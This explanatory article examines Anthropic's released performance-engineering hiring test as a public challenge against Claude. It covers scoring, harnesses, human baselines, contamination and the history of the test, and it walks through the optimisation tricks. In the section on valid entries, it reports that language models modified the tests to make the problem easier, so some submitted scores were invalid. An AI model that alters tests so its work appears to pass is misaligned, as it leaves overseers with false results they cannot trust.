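# Public challenges to beat an AI model at a published task, and what they show about evaluation

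## What an open challenge to a model consists of

In January 2026, Anthropic published a programming test that it had used since early 2024 to hire performance engineers, who make software run fast on specialised chips. Its model Claude Opus 4.5 had matched the best applicants within the test's two-hour limit. In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, the test's designer, Tristan Hume, invited anyone to attempt it without a time limit and to write to the company if their solution took fewer clock cycles than the model's 1487.

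An open challenge is a published task that anyone may attempt, with a scoring rule and a score to beat. Its purpose is to find someone who can do the task better than the model, whereas contests to write questions that models fail, or to break a model's safeguards, are meant to find a model's weak spots.

### The parts, and how each one changes a win

An open challenge to a model has seven parts: the task, the scoring rule, the reference score, the time budget, the permitted tools, the check on entries and the reward. If any of these changes, the same winning entry supports a different conclusion.

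Anthropic's task is to rewrite a slow but working program for a simulated chip so that it finishes in fewer clock steps, or cycles. The starting program is part of the task, and it differs between the models and the public entrants. According to the notes Anthropic (2026) published with the code, the model scores come from a version whose starting program already ran in 18,532 cycles, while the public version starts with a program almost eight times slower. This handicap would matter a good deal in a two-hour race but hardly matters with unlimited time.

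The scoring rule counts only cycles, so an unreadable program can win. *Research Update* (2025), from METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, shows how a narrow rule can overrate solutions in ordinary software work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model, passed the project maintainers' tests on 38% of the issues, but reviewers who read 15 of its solutions would have merged none of them as they stood. Hume describes the current work of Anthropic's performance engineers as tough debugging, systems design, verification and making Claude's code simpler. He concedes that these skills are hard to test objectively, and a low cycle count is weak evidence of most of them.

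The reference score is the model's published result, which entrants have to beat. Anthropic published six, from 2164 cycles for Claude Opus 4 down to 1363 for Opus 4.5. It invites people to write in if they get below 1487, the best score at the launch of Opus 4.5, so someone who reaches 1400 qualifies but still trails the best published Claude result. Anthropic warns that newer models may shift this threshold. It has not published the best human result, which it describes only as substantially better than all the others.

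A time budget is how long a person or a model may work on the task. In a casual session, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 1790 cycles, roughly matching the best human result in two hours. In the same month, according to Hume, people were still ahead of the model on the same test when there was no time limit. An hour is also not equivalent for people and models. Hume observes that people typically spend half of the two hours reading and understanding the problem before they optimise anything, while Claude works fast.

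Another part of a challenge is the set of tools it permits. Anthropic lets candidates use AI on this test, and the person who set the best two-hour score had made heavy use of Claude 4, so the human score in that tie was achieved with a model's help. An AI-assisted entry is a solution that a person submits after using a model to produce some or all of it. Unless the rules ban such entries, or at least require entrants to declare them, a win cannot show what people can do unaided.

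A valid entry does the original task under the original rules, with the tests unchanged. Every solution below 1300 cycles that Anthropic received on the first day was invalid because a language model had modified the tests to make the problem easier. Anthropic now asks entrants to confirm that the test folder is untouched and to report the cycle count that the official script prints. The investment firm Paradigm hosts a community leaderboard for the same task with stricter checks. According to Paradigm's *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge*, the judge runs each program on nine fresh random inputs and keeps the worst result, and trusted code does the scoring run so that the entrant's Python cannot interfere.

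The reward mostly affects who enters. Anthropic offers a recruiter's attention, which appeals more to people who want a job there than to experts who are happy working elsewhere. Because entrants choose to take part, which statisticians call self-selection, they do not represent any defined group of experts.

### What a model's score measures

A model tested on a task like this always runs in a harness, the software that gives it tools, runs its attempts and controls when it stops. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the agent harness, which lets the model act, from the evaluation harness, which runs the tasks and grades the results, but "harness" on its own commonly covers both.

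The harness can matter more than the choice of model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% after two changes: the model kept its private reasoning from one move to the next, and the software summarised long histories where the official harness cut them off. OpenAI has an interest in a better score for its own model, but ARC Prize, which runs the test, saw the same effect with a later model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reports that Astra scored 62.7% in a plain standard harness and, at the same effort setting, 98.6% in a harness that uses the memory features OpenAI built for it.

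*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) argues for evaluating the whole system, because results for the core model alone would not represent what people deploy. The paper acknowledges that a model's apparent intelligence then depends on its harness, as if a person became cleverer by picking up a calculator. A win in an open challenge is therefore a win over a model in a particular harness. An entrant at 1450 cycles has beaten Claude Opus 4.5 in one harness, but the same model reached 1363 cycles in Anthropic's improved harness.

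Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while working on a task, as opposed to during its training. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1579 cycles after two hours in Anthropic's harness and 1487 after eleven and a half, about 6% fewer cycles in nearly six times as long. A reference score therefore depends on how much test-time compute the developer chose to use.

### What a human score measures

A human baseline is a human result, measured under stated conditions, to compare with a model's result on the same task. Burnell and colleagues want a large sample of people who get the same instructions, response format and access to tools as the model. To assess general intelligence, they would recruit a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That sample would be useless for chip programming, where the relevant population is much harder to define.

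Even once the human players have been chosen, "human" performance can be defined in several ways. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper behind the puzzle games, gives three measures: the fewest moves possible for somebody who already understands the game, the fewest moves any tester needed on a first run, and the upper median of first runs, which is the official baseline. The second takes the best result on each level separately, so perhaps no single tester matched it across a whole game. ARC Prize recruited about 500 members of the public without regard to puzzle skill, and computed the median for each level only from those who finished it. It reports that people can solve 100% of the games, while OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the official scale. These figures are compatible because the first is about finishing, while the scale rewards finishing in few moves.

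*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, recommends that developers give summary statistics for the human group, a measure of uncertainty, and any important differences between the test people took and the one the model took. Anthropic's human figures fall well short of that. The company gives an approximate best score at two hours but no median or spread, and it keeps the record secret. Anthropic built the test for hiring, and hiring tests aren't designed as experiments. But tests built to evaluate models often have human baselines that are no better. METR (2026) notes that most of the good benchmarks in which agents optimise AI training methods report either no human baseline or only one at 8 or 40 hours.

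### How a test wears out

Contamination is the presence of a test's tasks or solutions in a model's training data or in what it can look up. There is clear evidence of it in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug-fixing problems drawn from public code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that models from three developers, including Claude Opus 4.5, could each reproduce the original fix or precise details of the problem text for certain tasks when prompted, which means they had seen at least part of the test. Any test on the open web can be contaminated, and once its solutions circulate, a later model's score is harder to interpret than a score from before publication.

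The usual way to stop models and their developers from preparing for a test is to keep its problems private. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and has 28 of the 48 problems used for scoring, with their solutions. The research group that runs the benchmark withholds the other 20, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Another defence is to write new problems. In First Proof, the best model scored 6 out of 10 on problems it had not seen before, according to *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026). An open challenge has neither protection for long, because anyone must be able to read the task.

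A test is saturated when it no longer separates the systems or people its makers wanted to rank. Anthropic's test was saturated as a two-hour exam because a candidate's best strategy was to hand the whole thing to Claude. Without the time limit, it still separated the strongest people from the model, so it makes little sense to call a test saturated without stating the time limit.

### Three comparisons that look alike

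"Humans beat the model" can mean that a person working alone beat a model, that a person using a model beat that model working alone, or that the best of many people beat the best of several model runs. In practice, one of these can be true when another is false.

Epoch AI staged the plain version, people without AI against a model, in 2025. About forty strong mathematics undergraduates and subject experts formed eight teams and had four and a half hours for 23 FrontierMath problems, with the internet allowed and generative AI banned. In Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* the average team solved 19% and OpenAI's o4-mini 22%, which on 23 problems is a draw. (Models have improved enormously since; the arithmetic is what keeps this contest useful.)

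Some challenges let the person use the model. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* that testing a person with a model measures something different from testing the model alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers and found that people with AI outperformed people alone by about half a standard deviation on average. But in the 171 results where the experimenters had also tested the AI by itself, the pair did worse than the better of the two alone, by about a third of a standard deviation. The studies vary widely, and an average over ordinary participants is a poor guide to the few experts who might win an open challenge. Still, the finding suggests that anyone who credits the person for an AI-assisted win should have to show that the person contributed. An AI-assisted entry at 1400 cycles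 would beat the published score, but to learn whether the person contributed anything, somebody would have to run the same model for as long without them. If the entrant used a newer model than Opus 4.5, the win may only reflect progress in models.

The comparison can also be skewed if one side gets more attempts. If a problem in Epoch AI's contest counts as solved when any of the eight teams solved it, the human score rises from 19% to 35%, well ahead of the model's. But this gives the humans up to eight attempts at each problem and the model only one. Models also score higher when their attempts are pooled. GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 Tier 4 problems in each of two runs, and eight different problems across the two.

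Evaluators write pass@*k* for the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^*k* for the chance that all of them do. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* and pass^*k* = *p*^*k*.

If a model has a 75% chance of succeeding on each attempt at a task, it has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts and about a 42% chance of succeeding all three times. A contest for the lowest cycle count resembles the first measure, because only the best attempt is recorded. Anthropic's challenge compares the best result from an unknown number of people, who may use models, with the best result from an unknown number of model runs.

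### Where the evidence comes from

Hume's account is a case report by the designer of one test at the company that sells the model, and it includes details no outsider could supply. Public entries show what somebody managed to do but rarely how many others tried, so statistical reasoning about best results has to make up for some of the missing information. Contests that give people and models equal time provide cleaner comparisons, but they are expensive and tend to be small as a result.

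Cumulative leaderboards, where each record builds on the last, have the longest histories. METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors in one competition to train a small language model quickly, and cautioned that such a list omits ideas that failed. The last type of challenge is an audit of a published test. OpenAI's reviewers examined 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that a model had not consistently solved, and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, then audited it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken.

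## How Anthropic's hiring test became a public challenge

In November 2023, Anthropic was preparing to train and launch Claude 3 Opus. It was spending considerably more than before on accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models, and had too few performance engineers for the added hardware. Hume asked people on Twitter to email the company, and more promising candidates replied than its interviewers had time to see. He spent two weeks writing a take-home test, which candidates do alone on their own computers, so that the company could find the best candidates with less staff time.

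### The original test

Hume thought take-home tests were worth improving, though engineers often dislike them because they find the problems generic and dull. Performance engineers have to understand systems that other people built and sometimes write their own debugging tools, and a fifty-minute interview leaves no time for either. His candidates had four hours and worked unobserved in their own editor.

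Hume wanted the task to resemble the job and to be fun, but not to require specialist knowledge, since people with good fundamentals can learn the specifics at work. So he left out deep learning and asked candidates to speed up a program that works through tree-shaped data on a simulated chip. He also wanted a wide spread of scores, so the task had to offer many separate chances to show skill, without any result depending on a single insight, and contain more work than even a strong candidate could finish. The extra work let him build a second version from the same problem and later made the test worth attempting without a time limit.

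Candidates could use AI on this test, although Anthropic's general rule, in *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process*, is that applicants do take-home tests without Claude unless told otherwise. Hume reasoned that long problems are harder for models to solve completely, so candidates could use AI as they would at work and still have to show some skill of their own. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had relaxed an earlier rule barring AI tools from its entire application process. Hume doesn't say whether the first version of the test allowed AI. Even if it did, a candidate in late 2025 had a far better model than a candidate in early 2024, so scores from different years don't measure quite the same thing.

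About 1,000 candidates completed the test over the next year and a half, and it helped Anthropic hire most of its current performance engineers. As evidence that the test led to good hires, Hume describes an early applicant who scored substantially higher than everyone else who had answered the Twitter post. He joined in early February and immediately began speeding up kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on a chip. He also worked around a compiler bug that was blocking a launch. Several of the team's highest performers came straight from undergraduate degrees, with résumés that showed little evidence of their ability.

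Hume was well placed to see all this, but his account isn't a validity study. He doesn't report a correlation between scores and later performance, and Anthropic could observe only the people it hired, so nobody knows how the rejected candidates would have done. Finding out would have required hiring some people with poor scores, which employers don't do just to collect data. The undergraduates are more persuasive evidence, because a company that selected by CV would probably have rejected them.

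Many candidates kept working past the four-hour limit because they were enjoying themselves. Their strongest solutions included complete small compilers that optimised the code automatically, and several tricks that Hume had not anticipated.

### How Claude caught up with the candidates

Claude had already solved one of Hume's interview questions. He wrote it in 2023 for live interviews and meant it to depend more on problem-solving than on knowledge. Claude 3 Opus solved the first part and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the second. Anthropic still uses the question because its other live questions are no harder for Claude.

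As Claude improved, the take-home test became less useful for comparing candidates, first the weaker ones and then the stronger ones. By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have scored higher if they had handed the whole task to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A hiring test can still work in that situation, because the employer only needs to rank the people near the top. But then Hume tried a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4, and its solution was better than almost every solution people had produced within four hours.

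He fixed this by finding the point in the problem where Opus 4 began to struggle and starting candidates there. He cleaned up the starting code and added features to the simulated chip to give the problem more depth. He also removed the part that involved dividing work among several processor cores, which Claude had already solved and which mostly slowed candidates down. Version 2 rewarded clever ideas more than debugging or writing a lot of code.

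Hume also cut the time limit from four hours to two because candidates had trouble finding a free half-day, which was delaying hiring by several weeks. The shorter limit probably helped the models, because people now had to spend a larger share of their time understanding the problem.

Version 2 lasted several months. When Hume gave it to a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, the model reached the pass mark in under an hour. After a hint from Hume about what score was possible, it matched the best human result for two hours of work by the end of the second hour. He then ran the model in Anthropic's internal harness, where it beat that result within two hours and kept improving.

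### Why Hume rejected a ban and a higher bar

Some of Hume's colleagues suggested banning AI from the test. He expected a ban to be hard to enforce, but that wasn't his main objection. People still did vital work at Anthropic using AI, so he thought he should be able to find a test that let them distinguish themselves while using it. He also wasn't ready to concede that people are better than models only at tasks longer than a few hours.

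Many other employers have moved their skills tests to supervised or in-person sessions to keep AI out. An October survey of 1,500 employers by the recruitment site ZipRecruiter put the share at around 70%, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic manager drops coding interviews after realizing Claude is better at them* (2026). Supervision deals with cheating, but it removes much of what Hume liked about a take-home test, which gave candidates a long session in familiar surroundings with nobody watching.

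Other colleagues proposed keeping the test but requiring candidates to do substantially better than Claude Code does alone. Hume thought this wouldn't work because Claude was so fast that candidates who tried to steer it would understand what it had done only afterwards, and their best strategy might be to sit back and watch. Anthropic's staff now have a similar problem. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produce.

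The remaining option was to design a new test, but Hume doubted that this was possible. He thought either Opus 4.5 would solve it too, or it would be too hard for any person to finish in two hours.

### The failed replacement

Hume based his first attempt at a new test on one of the trickier optimisations he had done at Anthropic, an efficient way to transpose data on Google's TPU chips. Transposing a table turns its rows into columns, which can be surprisingly slow on an accelerator because the chip's memory is split into banks, and simultaneous requests to the same bank have to wait for each other. Hume's method avoided these delays, called bank conflicts. He simplified the problem for a simulated machine and had Claude write the code for the test in under a day.

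Claude Opus 4.5 then found a solution that Hume hadn't considered, rearranging the whole computation to avoid transposing the data. This would not have worked in Hume's original case, so he changed the problem to rule it out. The model then made some progress but missed the most efficient solution, and the test briefly seemed to work. To be safe, Hume tried again with a setting that gives Claude Code longer to reason, and it solved the problem, including the bank conflicts.

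Hume thinks he chose the wrong subject because engineers on many kinds of chip have struggled with transposition and bank conflicts, so Claude's training data contains plenty about them. A model trained on the standard tricks doesn't need to work out a solution from first principles, as he did. This explanation is plausible, but he did not test it, for instance by comparing the model's performance on an equally hard problem with no such literature. It also doesn't fully explain the first solution, in which the model worked around the problem instead of applying a known trick.

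The episode also shows that a test can easily look safe when it isn't. If Hume had stopped after the run with the normal setting, Anthropic would have adopted a test that any candidate could pass by changing one option.

### The puzzle test that took its place

For the next attempt, Hume looked for a problem so unusual that a model's wider experience would be of little use. He was inspired by Zachtronics games, in which players write small programs under severe restrictions. In *Shenzhen I/O*, for example, a program is spread over several communicating chips, each with room for only about ten instructions and one or two stored numbers. Players who run out of storage learn to encode information in which instruction a chip will run next, since the chip has to keep track of that anyway.

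The new test is a set of puzzles of this kind. They use a tiny, heavily restricted set of instructions, and the shortest solution wins. Hume wrote one puzzle of medium difficulty and gave it to Claude Opus 4.5, which failed. He then wrote more, and colleagues who knew the problem less well than he did confirmed that they could still outperform Claude.

The code supplied with the test only checks whether a solution is valid and includes no tools for seeing what a program is doing. Candidates can add a few well-placed print statements or have a coding model build an interactive debugger in a few minutes. The test partly measures how they choose, so AI is still useful to them, but as of January 2026 it could not do the whole job.

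Hume expects scores to depend less on luck than in the original test, because the puzzles are largely independent of each other. If they were fully independent and equally variable, the random error in a candidate's average score would shrink with the square root of the number of puzzles, so four puzzles would give half the error of one. He also reports, without giving figures, that early scores correlated well with the quality of candidates' past work, and that one of his most capable colleagues did better than any candidate so far. Employers can already see the quality of past work from a CV, so it would be more useful to know whether the new test, like the original, finds good people whose CVs don't show their ability.

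There is less evidence that Claude does badly on the new test than that the test suits people. Hume mentions one puzzle that the model failed and his colleagues' comparison. He doesn't say whether he repeated the trial with the longer reasoning time that had let Claude solve the transposition problem, or in the harness where Opus 4.5 had done so well on version 2.

Hume had to give up his first design principle, that the test should give candidates a taste of the job. "Realism may be a luxury we no longer have," he writes, and he is sad to have lost the original's varied depth as well. The old test worked because it resembled real work, while the new one tests how people handle unfamiliar work. This weakens his reason for rejecting a ban on AI. He wanted to show that people can still distinguish themselves in a couple of hours with AI at hand, but the model had caught up on the realistic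 problems he tried, and he succeeded only by moving to a kind of problem that hardly anybody meets at work.

### The terms of the release

On 21 January 2026, with the new test in use, Anthropic released the old one for anyone to try without a time limit. The released version has version 2's instruction set, single core and better debugging tools, but slow starting code like version 1's. Documentation hosted on Mintlify gives the starting point as 147,734 cycles, while the models started from version 2's 18,532. To match Claude Opus 4.5's 1487 cycles, a member of the public has to make the program about 99 times faster, whereas the model made its starting code about 12 times faster. The final counts are still comparable because both use the same simulated machine, but the models began with some of the optimisation already done and could see how somebody else had done it.

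Anyone who gets below 1487 can email Anthropic's recruiters with their code and, ideally, a résumé. Anthropic especially wants to hear from people who come near the best solution it has seen. It offers no prize, sets no deadline and doesn't promise to interview anyone or publish the results. People who don't want to compete can apply in the usual way and take the new test.

Anthropic published these six scores with the code. The last column shows how many times faster each solution is than the code the models started from.

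| Cycles | Model | Conditions | Speed-up from 18,532 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2164 | Claude Opus 4 | many hours in the test-time compute harness | 8.6 times |
| 1790 | Claude Opus 4.5 | casual session in Claude Code; roughly the best human result in two hours | 10.4 times |
| 1579 | Claude Opus 4.5 | two hours in the harness | 11.7 times |
| 1548 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | many more than two hours of test-time compute | 12.0 times |
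| 1487 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.5 hours in the harness; best score at launch | 12.5 times |
| 1363 | Claude Opus 4.5 | many hours in an improved harness, after launch | 13.6 times |

Opus 4.5 did better in a casual session than Opus 4 had after many hours in the harness, so changing the model helped more than adding a lot of computation. More computation also helped, since Sonnet 4.5, given many more than two hours, scored slightly better than Opus 4.5 did in two. Hume says the later improvement to the harness was generic rather than tailored to this task. Anthropic gives exact running times only for the scores of 1579 and 1487.

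In November 2025, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* claimed that the new model had scored higher within the two-hour limit than any human candidate ever had. A footnote explains that this result used parallel test-time compute, in which the model makes several attempts and software selects from among them. A human candidate has time for only one serious attempt in two hours, so the comparison needs some care. The model's result is probably the 1579 in the table, although Anthropic doesn't say so.

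### The secret human record

The same footnote in Anthropic's announcement says that without a time limit, Opus 4.5 running in Claude Code matched the best human candidate ever. This is hard to reconcile with the open challenge, because Hume wrote two months later that the fastest human solution was substantially better than anything Claude had achieved, even with extensive test-time compute.

The November comparison was most likely with the best candidate within the two hours. The casual session that reached 1790 cycles, also in Claude Code, roughly matched that candidate's result. Someone may instead have submitted a much faster solution between November and January. Anthropic hasn't explained the difference, which matters because the premise of the challenge is that the best person is still ahead of the model.

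Anthropic refuses to say how far ahead the record is. It may want to avoid giving solvers a target, since knowing what is possible makes a problem easier. Outsiders don't know the record, how long it took, whether its holder used AI, or which version of the test it comes from. If it comes from version 1, which had a different instruction set and several cores, the count is not directly comparable with the six scores.

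### How far to trust the developer's account

Hume's account is the only direct source for most of this story. The Decoder's *Anthropic keeps rewriting its hiring test because Claude keeps beating the applicants* and the passage on the test in TechSpot's article both rely entirely on it, so the press coverage doesn't independently confirm it.

A first-hand account is good evidence of what Anthropic did and why. The strongest evidence in it is that the company twice replaced a hiring test it liked, and so could no longer compare new candidates directly with old ones. It probably didn't do that for publicity. The numbers deserve more caution because Anthropic has an interest in them. A model that beats job applicants is good advertising, and a challenge that people can still win attracts the applicants Anthropic wants. That is no reason to think the numbers are false, but it could have affected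 which ones the company chose to publish.

Outsiders can check only part of Anthropic's account. Anyone with access to Claude Opus 4.5 can run it on the public code and count the cycles, though from the slower start and without Anthropic's harness. They can't check the spread of candidates' scores, the human record or the link between scores and performance at work. Even if every detail is right, this is one test for one kind of job at one company, so it can't be used to estimate how many other hiring tests have had the same problem.

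### How long the replacement lasted

Hume ended his post by saying that Anthropic was curious how long the new test would last. The company does not appear to have answered publicly. TechSpot still described the puzzles as the current test at the end of October 2026, but it was drawing on the January post, so this is weak evidence that Anthropic still uses them and no evidence that they still work. Hume claimed only that Opus 4.5 had failed them, and Anthropic has since released several newer models, including Claude Opus 5 in July. Version 1 lasted well over a year and version 2 about half a year at most. It would be a little surprising if version 3 had lasted through 2026, though two earlier cases are limited evidence.

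At least one other team at Anthropic has stopped looking for a test that Claude can't pass. In October 2026, Felix Rieseberg, who has led engineering on the Claude Code desktop app, dropped the coding interview from his team's hiring (Cawley, 2026, *Anthropic hiring manager says he stopped giving coding interviews*; TechSpot). According to TechSpot, he had found such interviews a weak but real predictor of how people would do on his teams, until Claude became good at the exercises. He hasn't settled on a replacement, and for now he looks in applicants' portfolios for small prototypes that show taste and careful thinking. His choice fits a wider shift at the company, where Wilmers and colleagues found that hiring managers increasingly stress autonomy and judgment over technical expertise and implementation. But the change applies only to his team, and applicants elsewhere at Anthropic will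 probably still have to write some code.

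## How the published task works and what a good solution requires

The chip in Anthropic's test exists only as a simulator written in Python. Hume designed it to resemble Google's TPUs, but it leaves out much of what makes a real chip hard to predict. Entrants write Python code that generates a program for this chip. The simulator then runs the program and counts the clock cycles, which don't include the time the entrant's Python code takes to run. The program must leave the right answers in memory when it finishes.

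### The chip

On this chip, the programmer has to work out in advance which operations can run at the same time, whereas an ordinary processor does this in hardware during a run. Each of the chip's instructions is a bundle of operations that all happen in one cycle, a design called VLIW ("very long instruction word"). A walk-through of the simulator's code by trirpi, who works on AI kernels, lists what fits in one bundle: 12 arithmetic operations on single numbers, 6 arithmetic operations on vectors, 2 loads, 2 stores and 1 flow operation.

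A vector here is a row of eight numbers, and a vector operation applies the same calculation to all eight. A full bundle therefore does 12 + 6 × 8 = 60 calculations. Loads copy numbers from main memory, where the problem's data starts out, into a scratch memory of 1,536 words, each holding one number. Stores copy them back. All arithmetic reads from and writes to scratch memory. The flow operation can jump to another part of the program, but in this task it mainly selects one of two values depending on a condition.

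Two restrictions cause most of the difficulty. Results arrive only at the end of a cycle, so an operation can't use anything that another operation in the same bundle produces. A vector load fetches eight numbers that must be next to each other in memory, so a program has to load eight scattered numbers individually, which takes four cycles at two loads a cycle.

The starting program puts a single operation in each bundle and never uses vectors. That is why it needs 147,734 cycles.

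### The computation

Baidya, in *Anthropic's Kernel Optimization Challenge, Part 1*, pictures the task as 256 walkers moving down a tree. The tree has 2,047 nodes on 11 levels, from a single root at level 0 to 1,024 nodes at level 10, and each node holds a random number. Every walker starts at the root with a number of its own. In each of 16 rounds, a walker

1. looks up the number at its current node;
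2. combines that with its own number by XOR, which compares two numbers bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ;
3. puts the result through a hash, a fixed recipe for scrambling a number;
4. moves to the left child if the new number is even and to the right child if it is odd, or back to the root if it was already on the bottom level.

The hash has six stages of three operations each. A typical stage adds a constant to the number, separately shifts the number's bits to the left or right, and combines the two results. With 256 walkers and 16 rounds, there are 4,096 steps, so hashing alone takes 73,728 operations. At 60 operations a cycle, a program that computes the hash exactly as written needs at least 1,229 cycles.

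A walker can't start its next round early, because the hash determines where it goes. The walkers never affect one another, though, so a program can work on many at once. It handles them as 32 groups of eight, one vector per group. Even with the shortcuts described below, one group's hash takes eight or nine cycles per round, because each stage has to wait for the one before. The program therefore has to work on several groups at once to fill the bundles.

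### How selection gets around the memory limit

Each of the 32 groups needs eight nodes in each of the 16 rounds. That makes 512 group lookups, or 512 × 8 = 4,096 loads, which take at least 2,048 cycles at two loads a cycle. *Anthropics Compiler Challenge*, a blog post by a reader interested in compilers, includes this calculation but says a program can finish in under 1,000 cycles.

Claude Opus 4.5 needed Hume's hint because it had got stuck at a limit of this kind. It had stopped work after concluding that the chip couldn't fetch data any faster, which Hume says most people also conclude. He doesn't name the trick that got the model past the limit, but several entrants have published one that fits his description.

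Copying the whole tree into scratch memory and looking nodes up there doesn't work. The tree is too big, and the deeper problem, as *I tried Anthropic's Performance Takehome* (2026) explains, is that an instruction has to name the scratch addresses it uses in advance. A program can load from a calculated address in main memory, but not in scratch memory.

An effective method uses the fact that walkers near the top of the tree can be at only a few nodes. In the first round they are all at the root, so the program needs only one load for all 256. In the second round each walker is at one of two nodes. The program loads both numbers once, copies each across a whole vector, and uses one vector select per group to give every walker the right number, depending on whether its position is even or odd. With four possible nodes, each group needs three selects: two to choose within each pair of nodes,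 using the last bit of the position, and one to choose between the results, using the next bit. In general, level *k* needs 2^*k* − 1 selects for each group.

The walkers return to the root after 11 rounds, so over 16 rounds they visit levels 0 to 4 twice and the deeper levels once. Treating any one of the upper levels this way saves 512 loads, or 256 cycles of loading, but the work required roughly doubles with each level down.

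| Level | Nodes | Selects per group | Selects for all groups, both visits | Cycles of loading saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 256 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 64 | 256 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 192 | 256 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 448 | 256 |
| 4 | 16 | 15 | 960 | 256 |

The chip's single flow unit can do one select per cycle. Handling levels 0 to 3 with selects requires 704 of them and leaves 2,048 loads, which take 1,024 cycles. Loads and selects can share a bundle, so the apparent minimum halves to 1,024 cycles. Handling level 4 the same way would raise the total to 1,664 selects, and the flow unit would become the bottleneck.

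The arithmetic units can take over some of the selecting. If a bit is either 0 or 1, then *b* + bit × (*a* − *b*) equals *a* when the bit is 1 and *b* when it is 0. The chip can multiply and add in one vector operation, so this takes one operation if the program already has *a* − *b*, and two if it has to subtract first. *Anthropics Compiler Challenge* estimates that a program can save time by replacing more than 280 of the 512 group lookups. Levels 0 to 3 account for 256 of them, so the others must come from level 4 or deeper, for some groups only. With 280 replaced, the remaining 232 need 1,856 loads, or 928 cycles, which leaves room for a total below 1,000 cycles.

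### Why 1,092 cycles is not a floor

Once memory is no longer the limit, arithmetic becomes the main constraint. *I tried Anthropic's Performance Takehome* counts 16 operations for each step: one for the XOR with the node, 12 for the hash and three for the next position.

The hash comes down from 18 operations to 12 because three of its stages are multiplications in disguise. Shifting a number's bits three places to the left multiplies it by eight, so a stage that adds a number, the same number shifted by three and a constant *c* is just 9*x* + *c*. The chip can do that in one operation. The total is then

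256 × 16 × 16 = 65,536 operations, and 65,536 ÷ 60 ≈ 1,092 cycles.

The solver calls this a lower bound only "assuming we compute exactly as described". The condition matters because other entrants got the same answers with fewer operations.

*Beating Claude at the Kernel Optimization Challenge*, which describes a 1,158-cycle solution, merges two neighbouring stages of the hash. The earlier stage computes *y* = 33*x* + *c*, and the later one computes (*y* + *d*) XOR 512*y*, where *c* and *d* are constants. Substituting for *y* gives

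(33*x* + *c* + *d*) XOR (16,896*x* + 512*c*).

The program can compute *c* + *d* and 512*c* in advance, so two multiply-adds and an XOR can replace four operations. Saving one operation in every step reduces the count to 61,440, or 1,024 cycles.

The same solution also saves work between rounds. Near its end, the hash XORs the walker's number with a constant, and the next round begins by XORing the number with a node. XORs can be done in any order, so the program can apply the constant once to the preloaded nodes instead of to every walker's number. Because the constant is odd, leaving it out of the number swaps even and odd, so the program has to swap left and right to match. This shortcut works only before a round whose nodes the program has preloaded. Preloading levels 0 to 3 gives seven such rounds, which saves another 7 × 256 = 1,792 operations and brings the count to about 994 cycles.

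Two of the 16 rounds also don't need a next position. After the bottom level every walker returns to the root, and after the last round no walker moves again. Paradigm's judge checks the final numbers but doesn't require the final positions. Skipping three operations for each of the 256 walkers in these two rounds brings the count to about 969 cycles.

These sums don't prove that a 969-cycle program exists, because they ignore some of the bookkeeping for selection and the start and end of a run, when there isn't enough work to fill the bundles. But they explain how a model run listed on Paradigm's page could take 999 cycles, which would be impossible if 1,092 were a true minimum. (Paradigm warns that its model results are single runs that others might not reproduce.) A true minimum would have to hold for every possible way of computing the answers, and none of these calculations is that general.

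### From 2,107 cycles to 1,218

*I tried Anthropic's Performance Takehome* records the cycle count after each change, which makes it possible to see how much each idea was worth.

The solver wrote a small compiler instead of arranging the bundles by hand. One part lists all the operations as if scratch memory were unlimited. The other works out which operations depend on which results, then fills each bundle with operations whose inputs are ready. Once no remaining operation uses a stored number, the compiler can reuse its space for another.

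The first working version looked up every node in main memory and took 2,107 cycles, which is the 2,048-cycle load limit plus the time to load some constants and store the results. Keeping the root's number in scratch memory removed the lookups at level 0 and cut the count to 1,860. Using selection at level 1 cut it to 1,722, and also using it at level 2 cut it to 1,655. Adding level 3 would have cut it to 1,620, but that program needed at least 1,900 words of scratch memory and couldn't run.

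Each of these four changes should in theory remove 256 cycles of loading, but they saved 247, 138, 67 and 35 cycles. The solver attributed this to the compiler, which kept all the groups at roughly the same point in the tree. The load units sat idle for about 300 cycles while the groups were near the top, then all the groups reached the deep levels together and had to queue. Arithmetic was probably also becoming a limit. The compiler was using only the six vector units, which do 48 operations a cycle, and at that rate the 65,536 operations take 1,365 cycles however few loads there are.

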